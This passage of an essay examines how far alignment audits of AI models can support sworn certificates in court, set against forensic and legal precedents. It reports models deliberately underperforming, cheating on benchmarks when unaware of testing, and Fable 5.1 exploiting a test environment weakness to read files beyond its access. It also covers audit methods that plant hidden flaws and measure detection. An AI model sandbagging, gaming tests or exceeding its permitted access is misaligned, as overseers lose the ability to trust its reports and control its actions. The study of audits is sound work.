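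A more elaborate method is to suppress the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. These results are mildly reassuring, but Anthropic had no direct evidence that the method would expose a model that misbehaves only when it takes a situation to be real, and did not use the method in its most realistic sessions.

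Data from real use mostly avoids the problem, and Anthropic relies on it for that reason. But ordinary work seldom offers much temptation, so months of routine reports would not show what the bank's agent does when a reviewer is about to rate it.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also deliberately perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters for alignment because developers rely partly on what their models cannot do. Anthropic argued in April that Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out complex covert tasks, and so probably could not have hidden broad misalignment from its testers. But a model that was hiding misalignment would also have a reason to fail at covert tasks deliberately. Anthropic thought it unlikely that Mythos Preview had done this but could not rule it out.

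Anthropic found little sign of sandbagging in Mythos 5.1, and none in its monitoring of internal use. These findings are only as reassuring as the methods' ability to detect sandbagging. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained some models to underperform, and auditors who could only send prompts and read the answers failed to identify those models.

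The argument from inability has also weakened since April. Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

### Scenarios unlike real use

Anthropic says its audit has less coverage of very long tasks, groups of models working together, and languages other than English. It also says the audit needs more scenarios in which a task is impossible within the rules. The gap in coverage of long tasks would matter to the bank, whose agent works through 100,000 transactions a day.

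Rare behaviour is a problem even in familiar situations. If no session out of 4,100 had shown a certain behaviour, the upper limit on its rate would be about 0.07% by the rule of three, or 70 transactions a day at the bank. This calculation assumes the sessions were a random sample of the agent's work, but Anthropic's staff chose the scenarios to be unusual.

A case from outside testing shows how long rare behaviour can go unnoticed. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 used a weakness in a partner's test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity, but acknowledges that outside evaluators, rather than its own alignment evaluations, caught this case and the more serious cybersecurity incidents.

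### Audits of models with planted flaws

Alignment researchers have a counterpart to forensic examiners' proficiency tests. They train a model to have a hidden flaw, and auditors who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. If the researchers do this with many models, and include some with no planted flaw, they can measure the audit's detection and false alarm rates.

In a well-known study from 2025, four teams examined a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the way training scored its answers. Three teams found it. Anthropic reports the results of several later exercises:

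| Models that the auditors examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Ten models with instructions to behave oddly in some way | An automated auditor identified 7 |
| Four models with subtle misalignment from realistic variants of Anthropic's training | The audit rated all 4 as less aligned than comparison models |
| Three models trained to undermine Anthropic, and two harmless ones | A person working with an automated auditor identified all 3 and did not flag the other 2 |
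| One model that put bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file | The audit missed it |

These samples are too small to give useful rates. Seven detections out of ten is consistent with a true detection rate from 35% to 93%. No false alarms on two harmless models is consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 78%.

*AuditBench* is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They trained the models not to confess. An automated auditor, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It had ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

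The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation, and 58% of the time with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied text openings, had the model under test continue them, and gave the auditor the results. Tools for inspecting a model's internals helped less, and on average they made the auditor slightly worse on the hardest models.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and received the weaker training against confession. The average across all tools was only 22.2% on models that had learned it from example conversations and received the stronger training. An auditor who practised only on the easier models would be badly overconfident.

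The choice of scenarios also affected what the auditor found. Summaries from Petri, a public auditing program with its own list of scenarios, helped it find models that defer to users even when the users are wrong. It succeeded in 41 of 64 investigations with the summaries, compared with 17 without them. But the number of successes with models that withhold information to protect animals fell from 60 to 37. The auditor followed leads from the summaries and explored less by itself.

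A stronger auditor or a team of people with several weeks would probably do better than a small model working alone. *AuditBench* also cannot provide a false alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted flaw.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that before an audit there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw. The audit detects 80% of such flaws and raises a false alarm for 5% of sound models. Out of 1,000 models:

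- 100 have the flaw. The audit catches 80 and misses 20.
- 900 are sound. The audit wrongly flags 45 and passes 855.

So 875 models pass, and 20 of them have the flaw. A clean audit is real evidence, since it reduces the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 2.3%, but a signatory who swore that the model had no flaw would still be wrong about one time in 44.

The result depends strongly on the detection rate. The table keeps the 10% starting chance and the 5% false alarm rate, and uses success rates from *AuditBench* as rough substitutes for the detection rate of a full audit.

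| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 86.6% | Best tool, easiest models | 1.5% |
| 80% | Assumption in the example | 2.3% |
| 58% | Best tool, all models | 4.7% |
| 22.2% | Average across tools, hardest models | 8.3% |
| 0% | A flaw that the audit never triggers | 10.5% |

The last figure is slightly above 10% because the audit has removed some sound models and no flawed ones. The false alarm rate has less effect on a clean result. If it were 50% instead of 5%, the 2.3% would rise only to 4.3%. The same change would matter much more when the audit flags a model, because the chance that the model has the flaw would fall from 64% to 15%.

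The 10% starting chance is also a guess. If it were 30%, a clean audit with 80% detection would still leave about an 8.3% chance of a hidden flaw. Nobody can look up how often ordinary training produces such flaws, so a certificate should state the detection rate and let the reader supply the starting chance. DNA experts do the same when they report only a likelihood ratio.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

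The calculation assumes that auditors find natural flaws about as often as planted ones, but planted flaws may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training on one behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of a model, whereas a natural flaw may be more spread out. Some planted behaviours, such as constant flattery, also appear in ordinary conversation.

But researchers sometimes make planted flaws harder to find than natural ones. The models in *AuditBench* were trained to deny their flaws, while a model that developed a flaw by accident may have had no such training. Anthropic chose the behaviour that depended on a memory file because it would be hard for auditors to detect.

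The most realistic exercise is probably the one that audited four models from variants of Anthropic's own training process. The audit rated all four as worse than the comparison models, which is encouraging. But a brief manual review also found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in all the supposedly sound comparison models, so the audit's false alarm rate is unclear because nobody is sure which models are sound.

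Flaws found by other means offer a more direct check of the audit's detection rate. Anthropic's internal evaluations did not catch the cybersecurity incidents, and a manual review of training, not the audit, exposed the password guessing. These two misses by the audit count against an 80% detection rate. They are a biased sample, though, because a fair count would include natural flaws that the audit found first, as well as flaws that nobody has found, which are impossible to count.

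Detection also depends on how broad the flaw is. Anthropic considers misalignment that affects most of what a model does more dangerous, but easier to find, than misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It accepts that its audit provides less evidence about narrow flaws. An agent that leaves out innocent explanations only when writing about suspicious cash deposits would have a very narrow flaw, so the supplier's clean audit would only weakly support the bank's claim, even if the audit did detect 80% of broad flaws.

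### Alignment evaluation under the forensic tests

Alignment evaluation does fairly well on testability, the first *Daubert* factor, because planted-flaw exercises check whether an audit finds flaws already known to be there. The claim that a model "is aligned" is much less testable. No number of scenarios could confirm it for every situation, and a single quotation invented by the model would refute it. But testers can check a claim about a defined set of situations.

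Alignment assessment lacks a well-established error rate. Detection rates for individual tools run from about 22% to 87%, and the false alarm rate is almost unmeasured. Developers state their conclusions in words rather than as error rates. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) calls severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment "very unlikely". It bases this on four supporting claims about past models, deliberately bad training, the actual training and the alignment assessment, each of which it rates only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but if they share a blind spot, combining them this way understates the risk, just as multiplying two fingerprint examiners' error rates does when the same print could mislead both.

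The words can also change when no measured rate has. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September, kept the assessment at "low". Revising a judgement after bad news is sensible, but nobody outside the company can calculate how much less confident it has become.

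Peer review exists, though not in the usual scientific form. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly. Anthropic also used Claude Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the Mythos 5.1 assessment with internal discussions. The resulting review described the draft as accurate but listed some omissions, including two incidents that Anthropic said it could not describe without other organisations' permission. This was a useful check on candour, but it has a weakness as scientific review because Mythos 5 had also been used as the judge in the audit.

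Alignment has few controlling standards. Anthropic's audit scores are for comparing models and have no passing mark. The audit also keeps changing. Anthropic gave the investigator access to real computers for Mythos Preview, and added measures of sandbox escapes and biased reasoning for Mythos 5.1. These changes improve the audit, but they make it harder to say that two models passed the same test.

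Most researchers would accept that audits can find real problems, but they disagree about how far a clean audit supports a claim of safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment in that model is low, but describes the way Anthropic reaches its risk ratings as "ultimately" a matter of "vibes".

Blind testing is only partly in place. Auditors in planted-flaw exercises don't know what the flaw is, but they often know that there is one, which makes them look harder than they might in routine work. Developers could fix this by including flawed models in routine audits without telling the auditors. They could also avoid telling the judge model which model wrote a transcript, because Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. It is much harder to keep the model under test from realising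 it is being tested.

Outsiders can repeat *AuditBench* because Sheshadri and colleagues have published the models and the auditor. They cannot fully repeat Anthropic's own audit, since some sessions use the company's internal code and records of internal use. They can still run their own scenarios on the model Anthropic audited, and the case of the partner whose files Fable 5.1 read shows why they should.

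### Whether a young field deserves more patience

A defender of alignment evaluation could reply that forensic fields also began without error rates or blind tests. Fingerprint examiners testified for decades before the FBI published a well-designed study of their accuracy in 2011. Alignment auditing is only a few years old and already has a public collection of flawed models to practise on, so by this comparison it is developing faster than fingerprint analysis did.

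This is a good reason to fund the research, but not to accept unmeasured claims under oath, since courts are slow to reconsider a method once they have admitted it.

Alignment evaluation also differs from forensic testing in an important way: the AI system may respond to being measured, while forensic instruments and samples do not. A forensic examiner may take more care during a proficiency test, but that does not change the ridges on a finger.

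Testers can also try to measure that response by running the same cases with and without signs of a test, but the result may not hold for long. The line about a benchmark reduced cheating by 4 percentage points in Fable 5.1 and by 27 in Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released ten weeks later. A 2011 study of fingerprint examiners is still informative, but testers may need to repeat any correction for evaluation awareness for every new model.

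### In place of "the model is aligned"

The bank's officer could not defend "the model is aligned", and a single omission would make even the narrower sentence in the draft certificate false. A better statement would describe a situation that gives the agent an incentive to misbehave, report how often it did so, and state how well the testers could detect the flaw in question.

The bank could hire a testing firm to write account histories that each contain an innocent explanation, such as a weekly market stall. The agent's instructions would mention that reviewers prefer reports with one clear story. To measure its own detection rate, the firm would also examine 30 other agents without knowing which of them a separate team had trained to leave such explanations out. With invented results, the officer could then sign this:

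"In February, the testing firm ran the agent described in Annex A on 600 account histories that rewarded it for leaving out an innocent explanation. Two investigators found that it did so in 3 of the histories (0.5%; 95% interval 0.1% to 1.5%). Using the same procedure, the firm identified 8 of 10 agents that a separate team had trained to leave out such explanations, and wrongly flagged 1 of 20 that the team had not trained to do so. I do not know how often the agent recognised it was in a test. I know of no other case in which it left out evidence of this kind."

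## Who could sign, and what that person must know

The bank's officer would have seen little of what that statement describes. The testing firm wrote the 600 account histories, and two investigators read the agent's reports. Another company's engineers trained the model, and the bank's technicians kept the logs that identify it. In *R v Shephard*, a store detective could vouch for a till because she knew how it normally worked. Nobody knows every part of an AI system that well, and even specialists can be wrong about their own part, as Anthropic and Irregular were about the internet connection in their tests.

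The officer would therefore mostly be repeating what others had reported, which could keep much of the certificate out of evidence in an American criminal trial.

### The right to question whoever signed

The US Constitution gives anyone accused of a crime the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". Since 2004, this has meant that prosecutors cannot use a "testimonial" statement, broadly one made with a later trial in mind, unless its author testifies. The main exception is when the author is unavailable and the defence has already had a chance to cross-examine them. The rule applies even if the judge thinks the statement is reliable.

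The US Supreme Court applied this rule to laboratory certificates in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009). Analysts had sworn before a notary that bags the police had seized contained cocaine, and the prosecution used their certificates without calling the analysts to testify. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this violated the defendant's right to confront the witnesses against him. The certificates gave only the result, so he could not tell which tests the analysts had run or how much judgement those tests required. The prosecution argued that he could have called the analysts himself, but the Court replied that prosecutors must bring their own witnesses to court.

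*Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011) concerned a driver whose blood alcohol measured 0.21, above the 0.16 threshold for an aggravated offence. By the trial, Curtis Caylor, the analyst who had signed the certificate, was on unpaid leave for an undisclosed reason. The prosecution called a colleague to testify who knew the machine but had not watched the test. New Mexico's highest court accepted this because Caylor had merely copied down the machine's number.

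The US Supreme Court disagreed, because Caylor had certified more than the test result. He had confirmed that the seal on the sample was unbroken, that the sample's number matched the report's, and that he had followed the laboratory's procedure. He had also left the "remarks" section blank, which indicated that nothing had affected the validity of the analysis. His colleague could not know whether these statements were true. Similarly, if a form for AI systems had a space for known faults, a technician who left it empty would in effect be certifying that there were none.

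In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst who had tested the suspected drugs no longer worked at the laboratory. A colleague read her notes, described her tests to the jury, and gave his own "independent opinion", which was the same as hers. The Court held that he had become her mouthpiece, since his opinion had value only if her notes were true. He could have described the laboratory's usual procedures or answered hypothetical questions, but the prosecution would have had to prove any facts the questions assumed. Justice Alito agreed with the result but called the majority's reasoning a "crippling wound on modern evidence law", since experts routinely rely on facts they did not observe.

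The bank's officer would be in much the same position as that colleague. An officer who swears that "two investigators found" three omissions in 600 reports is passing on the investigators' findings as true. If the prosecutor wanted to use that sentence against the customer, the investigators might have to testify.

### Which statements about a system need a witness

Not everyone who has worked on a machine must appear. According to *Melendez-Diaz*, prosecutors can choose which steps they need to prove, but if the defendant objects, any testimony they use must be live. For the bank's agent, the answer would probably depend on the kind of statement:

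- A records clerk has traditionally been able to certify that a document is a true copy, but not to interpret it. The bank's custodian could probably do this for the agent's report without appearing.
- A clerk who certifies that a search found no record can be questioned if that absence is evidence of guilt. The Court cited a 1903 Michigan decision as an example, so the state's 1939 law on "no record" certificates may be of little use against a defendant who objects.
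- Routine maintenance records "may well qualify as nontestimonial". *Smith* suggests the same for records that a laboratory makes mainly for accreditation or quality control. If the bank tested the agent in February just to see whether it worked, the results might come in without the testers.
- If the bank ordered the same test after the prosecutor asked for a certificate, the testers would probably have to appear.

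Under the last two rules, a routine test is better evidence in one way, because nobody designed it to win this case, but the defence has less right to question the people who ran it. It is also unsettled which statements count as testimonial. The majority in *Smith* looked to a record's primary purpose but left the Arizona courts to decide whether the analyst's notes were testimonial. Justice Thomas would look at how formal a statement is, a test that would normally cover a sworn certificate but not an ordinary log. Justice Gorsuch doubted that the "primary purpose" test has a basis in the Constitution.

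A trial may take place years after a test, and the tester may have changed jobs by then. In a part of her *Bullcoming* opinion that only one other justice joined, Justice Ginsburg pointed out that the colleague could have retested the blood and testified about his own result. Retesting should often be easier with AI. A new tester could run the same 3,000 transactions through the same version of the agent, if the developer had kept it. An investigator who had judged the answers would be harder to replace, because someone else would have to judge them again.

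Most certificates would never lead to an appearance. Many states have notice-and-demand laws, under which the prosecution gives notice that it will use a certificate and the defendant must object in time or lose the objection. The constitutional right also doesn't apply in civil cases or before regulators, where a signatory could more easily rely on other people's work.

### Testing a source that cannot take an oath

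The agent's report raises a different problem, because no person reached its conclusion. *Bullcoming* did not decide whether a machine's raw output can count as testimony. Lower courts have usually held that it cannot, and Sites, a law professor, reports that many have also found no right to cross-examine the machine's operators.

*Machine Testimony* (Roth, 2017) describes a man charged with illegally re-entering the United States who said officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. An officer entered GPS coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a labelled tack on the American side. The appeals court accepted that the tack would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had put it there, but held that the hearsay rule did not apply because a program had done so.

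Roth thinks this misunderstands the source of the claim. Programmers and operators influence what a machine reports, but perhaps none of them made the claim, just as an expert's teachers do not make the expert's claims. The machine can still mislead a jury through what Roth calls "black box dangers": its design may make it give false answers, its output may be ambiguous, or its analysis may be wrong. For example, the bank's agent might have learned in training to omit innocent explanations, it might use the word "suspicious" without making clear how strong the evidence is, or it might misread the date of a deposit.

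Roth then compares machine accusations to the written statements that English magistrates once took in private and prosecutors read out at trial. The statements looked impressive, but the accused could not probe their mistakes or omissions. Software built for prosecutions could have the same effect and let the people behind it avoid responsibility for the accusation. In one New York murder case, the prosecutor kept looking until she found a DNA program that would include the suspect as a possible contributor.

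Courts have mostly rejected this comparison because a machine makes no solemn declaration and doesn't know that anyone will use its output in a trial. Roth accepts that this is an understandable reading of current law but thinks the machine's ignorance is beside the point. For Roth, confrontation should mean a fair chance to expose a source's weaknesses, which for a machine might include:

- access before trial, so that the defence can change the inputs or assumptions and see how the output changes
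- the results of earlier runs, in case the prosecution chose the most helpful one
- the source code, where someone needs it to prepare a reply
- standards for design and testing, with a public committee setting important assumptions instead of the vendor
- a chance to watch while the operator enters the data for the case.

Lawmakers could require most of these without deciding that a machine is a witness. Earlier runs would be especially useful for the bank's agent, because its reports vary. A lawyer could also type questions to the agent, but this would be a poor substitute for cross-examination, because its answers would be new output and might not accurately explain how it reached its original conclusion.

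Welton (2024) also proposes confrontation rights that fit particular machines, partly to answer judges who consider such rights impossible or impractical. *Beyond Cross-Examination* supports Cheng and Nunn's proposal to let opponents examine standardised processes directly, but rejects their view that courtroom safeguards are a waste of time for evidence from those processes. The disagreement seems partly unnecessary, because tests and questions reveal different things. The defence could run the agent to learn how often it flags market traders, and question the tester to learn whether any failed runs were left out.

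### India's two signatures

India's new evidence act, the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, which replaced an 1872 statute in July 2024, already divides a certificate between two people. Saxena (2026), in *How Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam Has Transformed Digital Evidence*, considers the act a significant change, although critics mostly dismiss India's new criminal laws as colonial statutes with Indian names.

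Section 63 of the act requires a two-part certificate for electronic records. The person in charge of the device, or of the activity that used it, completes Part A. This person identifies the device, states that it was working properly or that any fault did not affect the record, and gives the record's hash. An expert completes Part B, identifying the device again and repeating the hash. As under England's section 69, signers need only state these things to the best of their "knowledge and belief".

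The form makes poor use of the expert, who confirms the hash but does not have to say whether the device worked. The person in charge makes that statement and may know nothing about software. If the bank used this form, a compliance manager would vouch for the agent's operation, and a specialist would confirm only the file's source and identity.

Section 63 does not define "expert". Another section refers to examiners of electronic evidence, whom the government appoints under section 79A of the Information Technology Act, but it is unclear whether Part B requires one of them or accepts any skilled person. *Unseen Burden Of Electronic Evidence* (Makhija and Sharma, 2026) describes how phones, CCTV cameras and messaging applications have become important sources in criminal investigations, so courts could be left waiting for a limited number of examiners if Part B requires one. Accepting any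 skilled person would let a party choose almost anyone with some computer training.

A party may also be unable to get the person who controls the device to sign. In *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar* (2020), under the old act, election officials refused to certify video recordings that a candidate's opponents needed. India's Supreme Court held that the certificate was mandatory unless the original device was brought to court, but excused the opponents because they had done everything they could to get the certificate. That is fair to a party who needs a stranger's records, but a bank that chose its AI supplier has a weaker excuse, since it could have made the supplier's cooperation a condition of the contract.

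### Executives who certify accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 deals more directly with a signatory who cannot know everything. Congress passed it after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that, based on their "knowledge", the report contains no material falsehood and the accounts fairly present the company's finances.

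They must also certify how they came to know this. They confirm that they have designed controls so that others in the company will bring material information to them, that they have recently evaluated those controls, and that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by people with an important role in the controls. Many companies support this with sub-certifications, in which division heads sign similar statements about their own figures. The act doesn't require these, but without them a chief executive might find it hard to explain what the signature was based on.

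There is some evidence that reporting improved. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies' use of accounting estimates to manipulate profits rose until 2002 and then fell significantly. However, companies increasingly managed their profits through real decisions, such as cutting research spending, which can harm the business even if the accounts are accurate. An AI developer that had to certify one test score might similarly improve that score and neglect everything else.

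It is hard to tell how much of this the signatures caused, because the act also created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to assess their controls. An earlier order, also in 2002, made the heads of 947 large companies swear to their accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no meaningful market reaction. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found small share-price gains for banks, especially those whose finances were harder for outsiders to judge. If Hirtle's result generalises, certificates may be most useful where readers can check least for themselves, as with AI.

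Executives can also use the word "knowledge" as a defence. Prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of HealthSouth, with certifying false accounts, and all five of the company's former finance chiefs admitted taking part in the fraud. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his staff had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later, a judge in a civil case found that he had known. The statements about controls are valuable because an executive who honestly doesn't know about a fraud is still more likely to know whether anyone set up a way to report one.

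### A named person for medical devices

European law on medical devices requires the manufacturer to name someone closer to the work. Under Article 15 of the Medical Device Regulation, this person needs either a relevant degree and at least a year's experience in regulation or quality management for medical devices, or four years of such experience. The job includes making sure that:

- staff properly check each device's conformity before release
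- the technical documents and declaration of conformity are up to date
- the company monitors devices in use and reports serious incidents.

The manufacturer must not penalise this person for doing the job properly. If several people share the job, the manufacturer must set out each person's responsibilities in writing. Both rules would suit AI certificates. An engineer who refuses to sign the day before a product launch needs protection, and a written division of work would help a court decide whom to call as a witness.

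The comparison is weaker on what conformity means. A manufacturer can check an infusion pump against a specified flow rate, but the bank's agent has no complete specification, so the named person could certify only that the agent met stated limits in stated tests.

### Which clauses the developer and the bank could sign

The most defensible arrangement for the bank's agent would combine parts of all three systems. People with different knowledge would sign different parts of the certificate, as in India. Each signatory would have the right experience and protection from retaliation, as in the medical device industry. An executive would then certify the process used to collect their statements, as under Sarbanes-Oxley.

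| Clause | Who could sign | What this person could not vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The engineer who keeps the bank's logs; for a hosted model, an engineer at the developer | Whether that version works well |
| Conditions of use | The bank manager who controls the agent's instructions, data and permissions | Changes that the developer made out of sight |
| Training | The developer's head of training data, with the manifest and run log attached | How the bank used the model |
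| Error rate | The person who ran the bank's test, with statements from the investigators who judged the cases | Accounts unlike those in the test |
| Alignment, for the model in general | The head of the developer's alignment evaluations | The agent's behaviour under the bank's instructions |
| Alignment, for omissions from reports | The leader of the testing firm's work | Situations that the firm did not create |
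| Collection of the statements | A bank executive | The truth of each statement, except where the executive checked it |

Some failures could go undetected if each company checked only its own records. Suppose the developer's tests show that the model rarely omits evidence, and the bank's instructions, which ask for one clear story, look harmless to its staff. The model and those instructions together might still produce an agent that often leaves out the market stall, so somebody has to test the complete agent. The bank is the natural choice to arrange that test, because it put the system together and knows what its instructions encourage.

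The bank also needs to secure the developer's help before a case arises. Its contract could require the developer to sign a statement about each version, keep copies of old versions, and provide a witness if a court demands one. A bank that downloads an open-weight model may have no contract with the developer. It could calculate the hash itself, but perhaps nobody would be willing to sign the training clause. The certificate should then omit that clause and state that the bank does not know how the developer trained the model.

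### How the facts would reach the signatory

If subordinates sign statements that contain a mistake, their superiors can repeat it in their own statements at every level. This would have happened if Anthropic's testers had sworn to what they believed about the internet connection. A company can reduce this risk by having people outside the chain of command check the underlying records.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving this work to internal auditors who report directly to the board. Banks and listed companies already have internal audit departments. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to make somebody responsible for assurance about how they manage severe risks, and to report the results to the board. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that checks at AI developers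 went beyond particular models and security systems to cover how the whole company was run.

The paper distinguishes audits of the model, the systems around it, and the company's governance. A model audit might examine whether a dangerous-capability test measured real behaviour. A systems audit might check access controls and logs, and a governance audit might check whether anyone could actually stop a release. Findings about a model go out of date fastest. The paper cites an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss several.

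For a certificate, the process might work like this:

1. The head of each team signs a statement about the team's own work, attaches the records, and lists every known exception.
2. Internal auditors choose some of the statements and compare them with the raw records. They might read a random sample of grader inputs to see whether the model's reasoning was hidden, or try to connect to the internet from a test machine.
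3. The auditors send their findings to the board and the signatory, including any disagreement with a team.
4. The signatory removes or corrects any clause that the records do not support, and keeps the auditors' report in case a court asks for it.

The second step depends on access. Gomez and colleagues note that auditors who can see code, logs and test results provide better assurance, but each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. They suggest that an internal head of audit could bring in outside specialists and limit what each one sees. Internal staff are easier to trust with secrets but less independent of the company, whose managers may not want bad news before a launch.

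In a criminal trial, the audit report would not replace testimony from the people whose work it describes. An auditor who had read 30,000 grader inputs could testify about that work, but one who had only reviewed an engineer's notes would face the same objection as the substitute analyst in *Smith*.

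## Independent checks and penalties for a false certificate

In New Jersey, a state trooper had to recalibrate each police breath-test machine at least every six months and sign a certificate confirming that he or she had followed the official procedure. In October 2015, a supervisor concluded that Sergeant Marc Dennis had skipped a step on three machines and certified them anyway. Dennis had calibrated machines for seven years, and prosecutors counted 20,667 people who had given breath samples on them. In *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), the Supreme Court of New Jersey had to decide whether courts could rely on results from machines calibrated without that step.

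The step was a temperature check. To calibrate a machine, the trooper heats liquids of known alcohol strength to 34°C, so that their vapour imitates human breath, and checks the machine's readings. An expert testified that an undetected error of one degree would throw those readings off by 7%, which could make a driver at a legal 0.075% read just over the 0.08% limit. The procedure therefore required a thermometer traceable to NIST's standards through an unbroken chain of comparisons.

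Two other probes measured the temperature. The state argued that they made the thermometer unnecessary, and that ten things would have to go wrong at once to affect a result. But Draeger, the company that makes the machine, had also made and calibrated both probes, so one mistake in its laboratory could affect all of them. The scientist who designed the procedure had added the thermometer for that reason. A retired judge, whom the court had appointed to hear the evidence, found that three fairly minor errors would be enough to affect a result.

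The court ruled that results from machines calibrated without the thermometer were inadmissible because nobody could say how uncertain the readings were. It didn't find that any particular reading was wrong.

### What a check would have needed to see

Another trooper exposed Dennis, whose certificates had not revealed the problem. According to the prosecution's reply to *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of Defendant-Appellant* (2024), which Dennis's lawyer, Kirsch, wrote for a later appeal, the trooper accused him of calibrating three machines with a thermometer that had a dead battery. The supervisor took those machines out of service, and Dennis did no more calibrations.

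Troopers wrote the thermometer's serial number on the calibration records, but not the temperature it showed, so an auditor could have read every certificate Dennis signed and found nothing wrong. The state agreed that nobody could corroborate whether Dennis had used the thermometer when he calibrated the machine that tested Eileen Cassidy, the driver in the 2018 case.

The court urged the state to have troopers write down the readings. That would help against forgetfulness, but a trooper willing to skip the measurement could also write "34.0" without taking a reading. Timestamped readings stored by the thermometer itself would be better evidence, and so would unannounced inspections. Retesting the machine later could show whether it was accurate on the day of the retest, but not whether the trooper had followed the procedure six months earlier.

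Records of AI tests, such as connection logs, should likewise come from software that the tester cannot edit.

### Finding everyone who relied on it

Cassidy pleaded guilty to drunk driving on 8 September 2016, solely because of her breath test. The state police had known about the problem for eleven months, but prosecutors did not charge Dennis until 19 September. Cassidy died before the court cleared her. More than 13,000 of the 20,667 cases had ended in findings of guilt (Supreme Court of New Jersey order, 2019).

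*State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024), a decision of the Supreme Court of New Jersey, describes how difficult it was even to compile the list. The state started with 27,833 test records and removed 7,166 in which the machine had reported no alcohol level. Another retired judge later found that the state had not identified or notified everyone it should have. The police unit responsible for the machines did not have copies of all Dennis's calibration records, so in 2023 its staff had to collect them from police stations. One calibration was dated 16 May 2011 on the certificate and 16 June in the database.

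In February 2025, more than nine years after the discovery, the New Jersey Attorney General's *State of New Jersey v. Thomas Zingis* (2025) announced that the public could now consult two documents to help determine whether a breath test was affected.

The bank's review agent screens 100,000 transactions a day, so a certificate that was false for 90 days would cover nine million decisions. The bank could make those decisions much easier to trace by numbering its certificates and having the software print the current certificate's number on every report.

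### What happened to the signatory

In May 2022, a jury acquitted Dennis of every charge about the calibrations. It convicted him of keeping a police identity card while suspended and using it to avoid traffic tickets, for which he was sentenced to five years in prison, according to the New Jersey Attorney General (2023). Bloomberg Law's *No Mistrial for Fired NJ Trooper Over Jury Coercion Concerns* (2025) reports that he later failed to get a new trial.

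Prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Dennis knew the certificates were false, and the records contained no temperatures that could help either side, so the acquittal doesn't establish that the certificates were true. The results could be unusable in court even though nobody was guilty of a crime.

Prosecutors in Michigan had more success in a similar case. Two technicians created fictitious documents showing that they had completed diagnostic tests and repairs on two breath-test machines, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *DataMaster Defendant Sentenced Following Guilty Verdicts* (2022). One pleaded guilty to all nine charges he faced and received 36 months' probation. A jury convicted the other in the same month that Dennis was acquitted, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *DataMaster Defendant Found Guilty by Eaton Co Jury* (2022). People who falsify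 such records can therefore face criminal penalties, but only if prosecutors can prove what they did and what they knew.

### The perjury clause in California's SB 1047

In 2024, California nearly required AI developers to make sworn statements. SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. An early version required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify each year under penalty of perjury that the developer was complying with the bill's safety requirements.

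Investors and start-up founders objected that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how someone would misuse a model. Wiener replied that perjury requires a knowing lie, so an honest mistake would not be a crime.

The reply is right about an officer who believes the certificate, but it doesn't cover a careless one. Under section 125 of California's Penal Code, stating something without qualification when you do not know it to be true is equivalent to stating something you know to be false. An officer who sincerely believed the certificate would still have a defence, but one who signed without reading it, and had no belief either way, might not. The critics' fear was therefore exaggerated, but a busy executive would have had good reason to ask for evidence before signing.

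In August 2024, Wiener replaced the sworn certificate with a statement of compliance, which the same officer would sign and send to the state's attorney general. The amended bill had no criminal penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, mainly because it singled out the most expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were. The veto is therefore weak evidence of whether the perjury clause would have worked.

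### The rules that replaced it

Later laws mostly penalise companies for false statements rather than requiring an officer to swear that the statements are true. The newest proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte. AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026.

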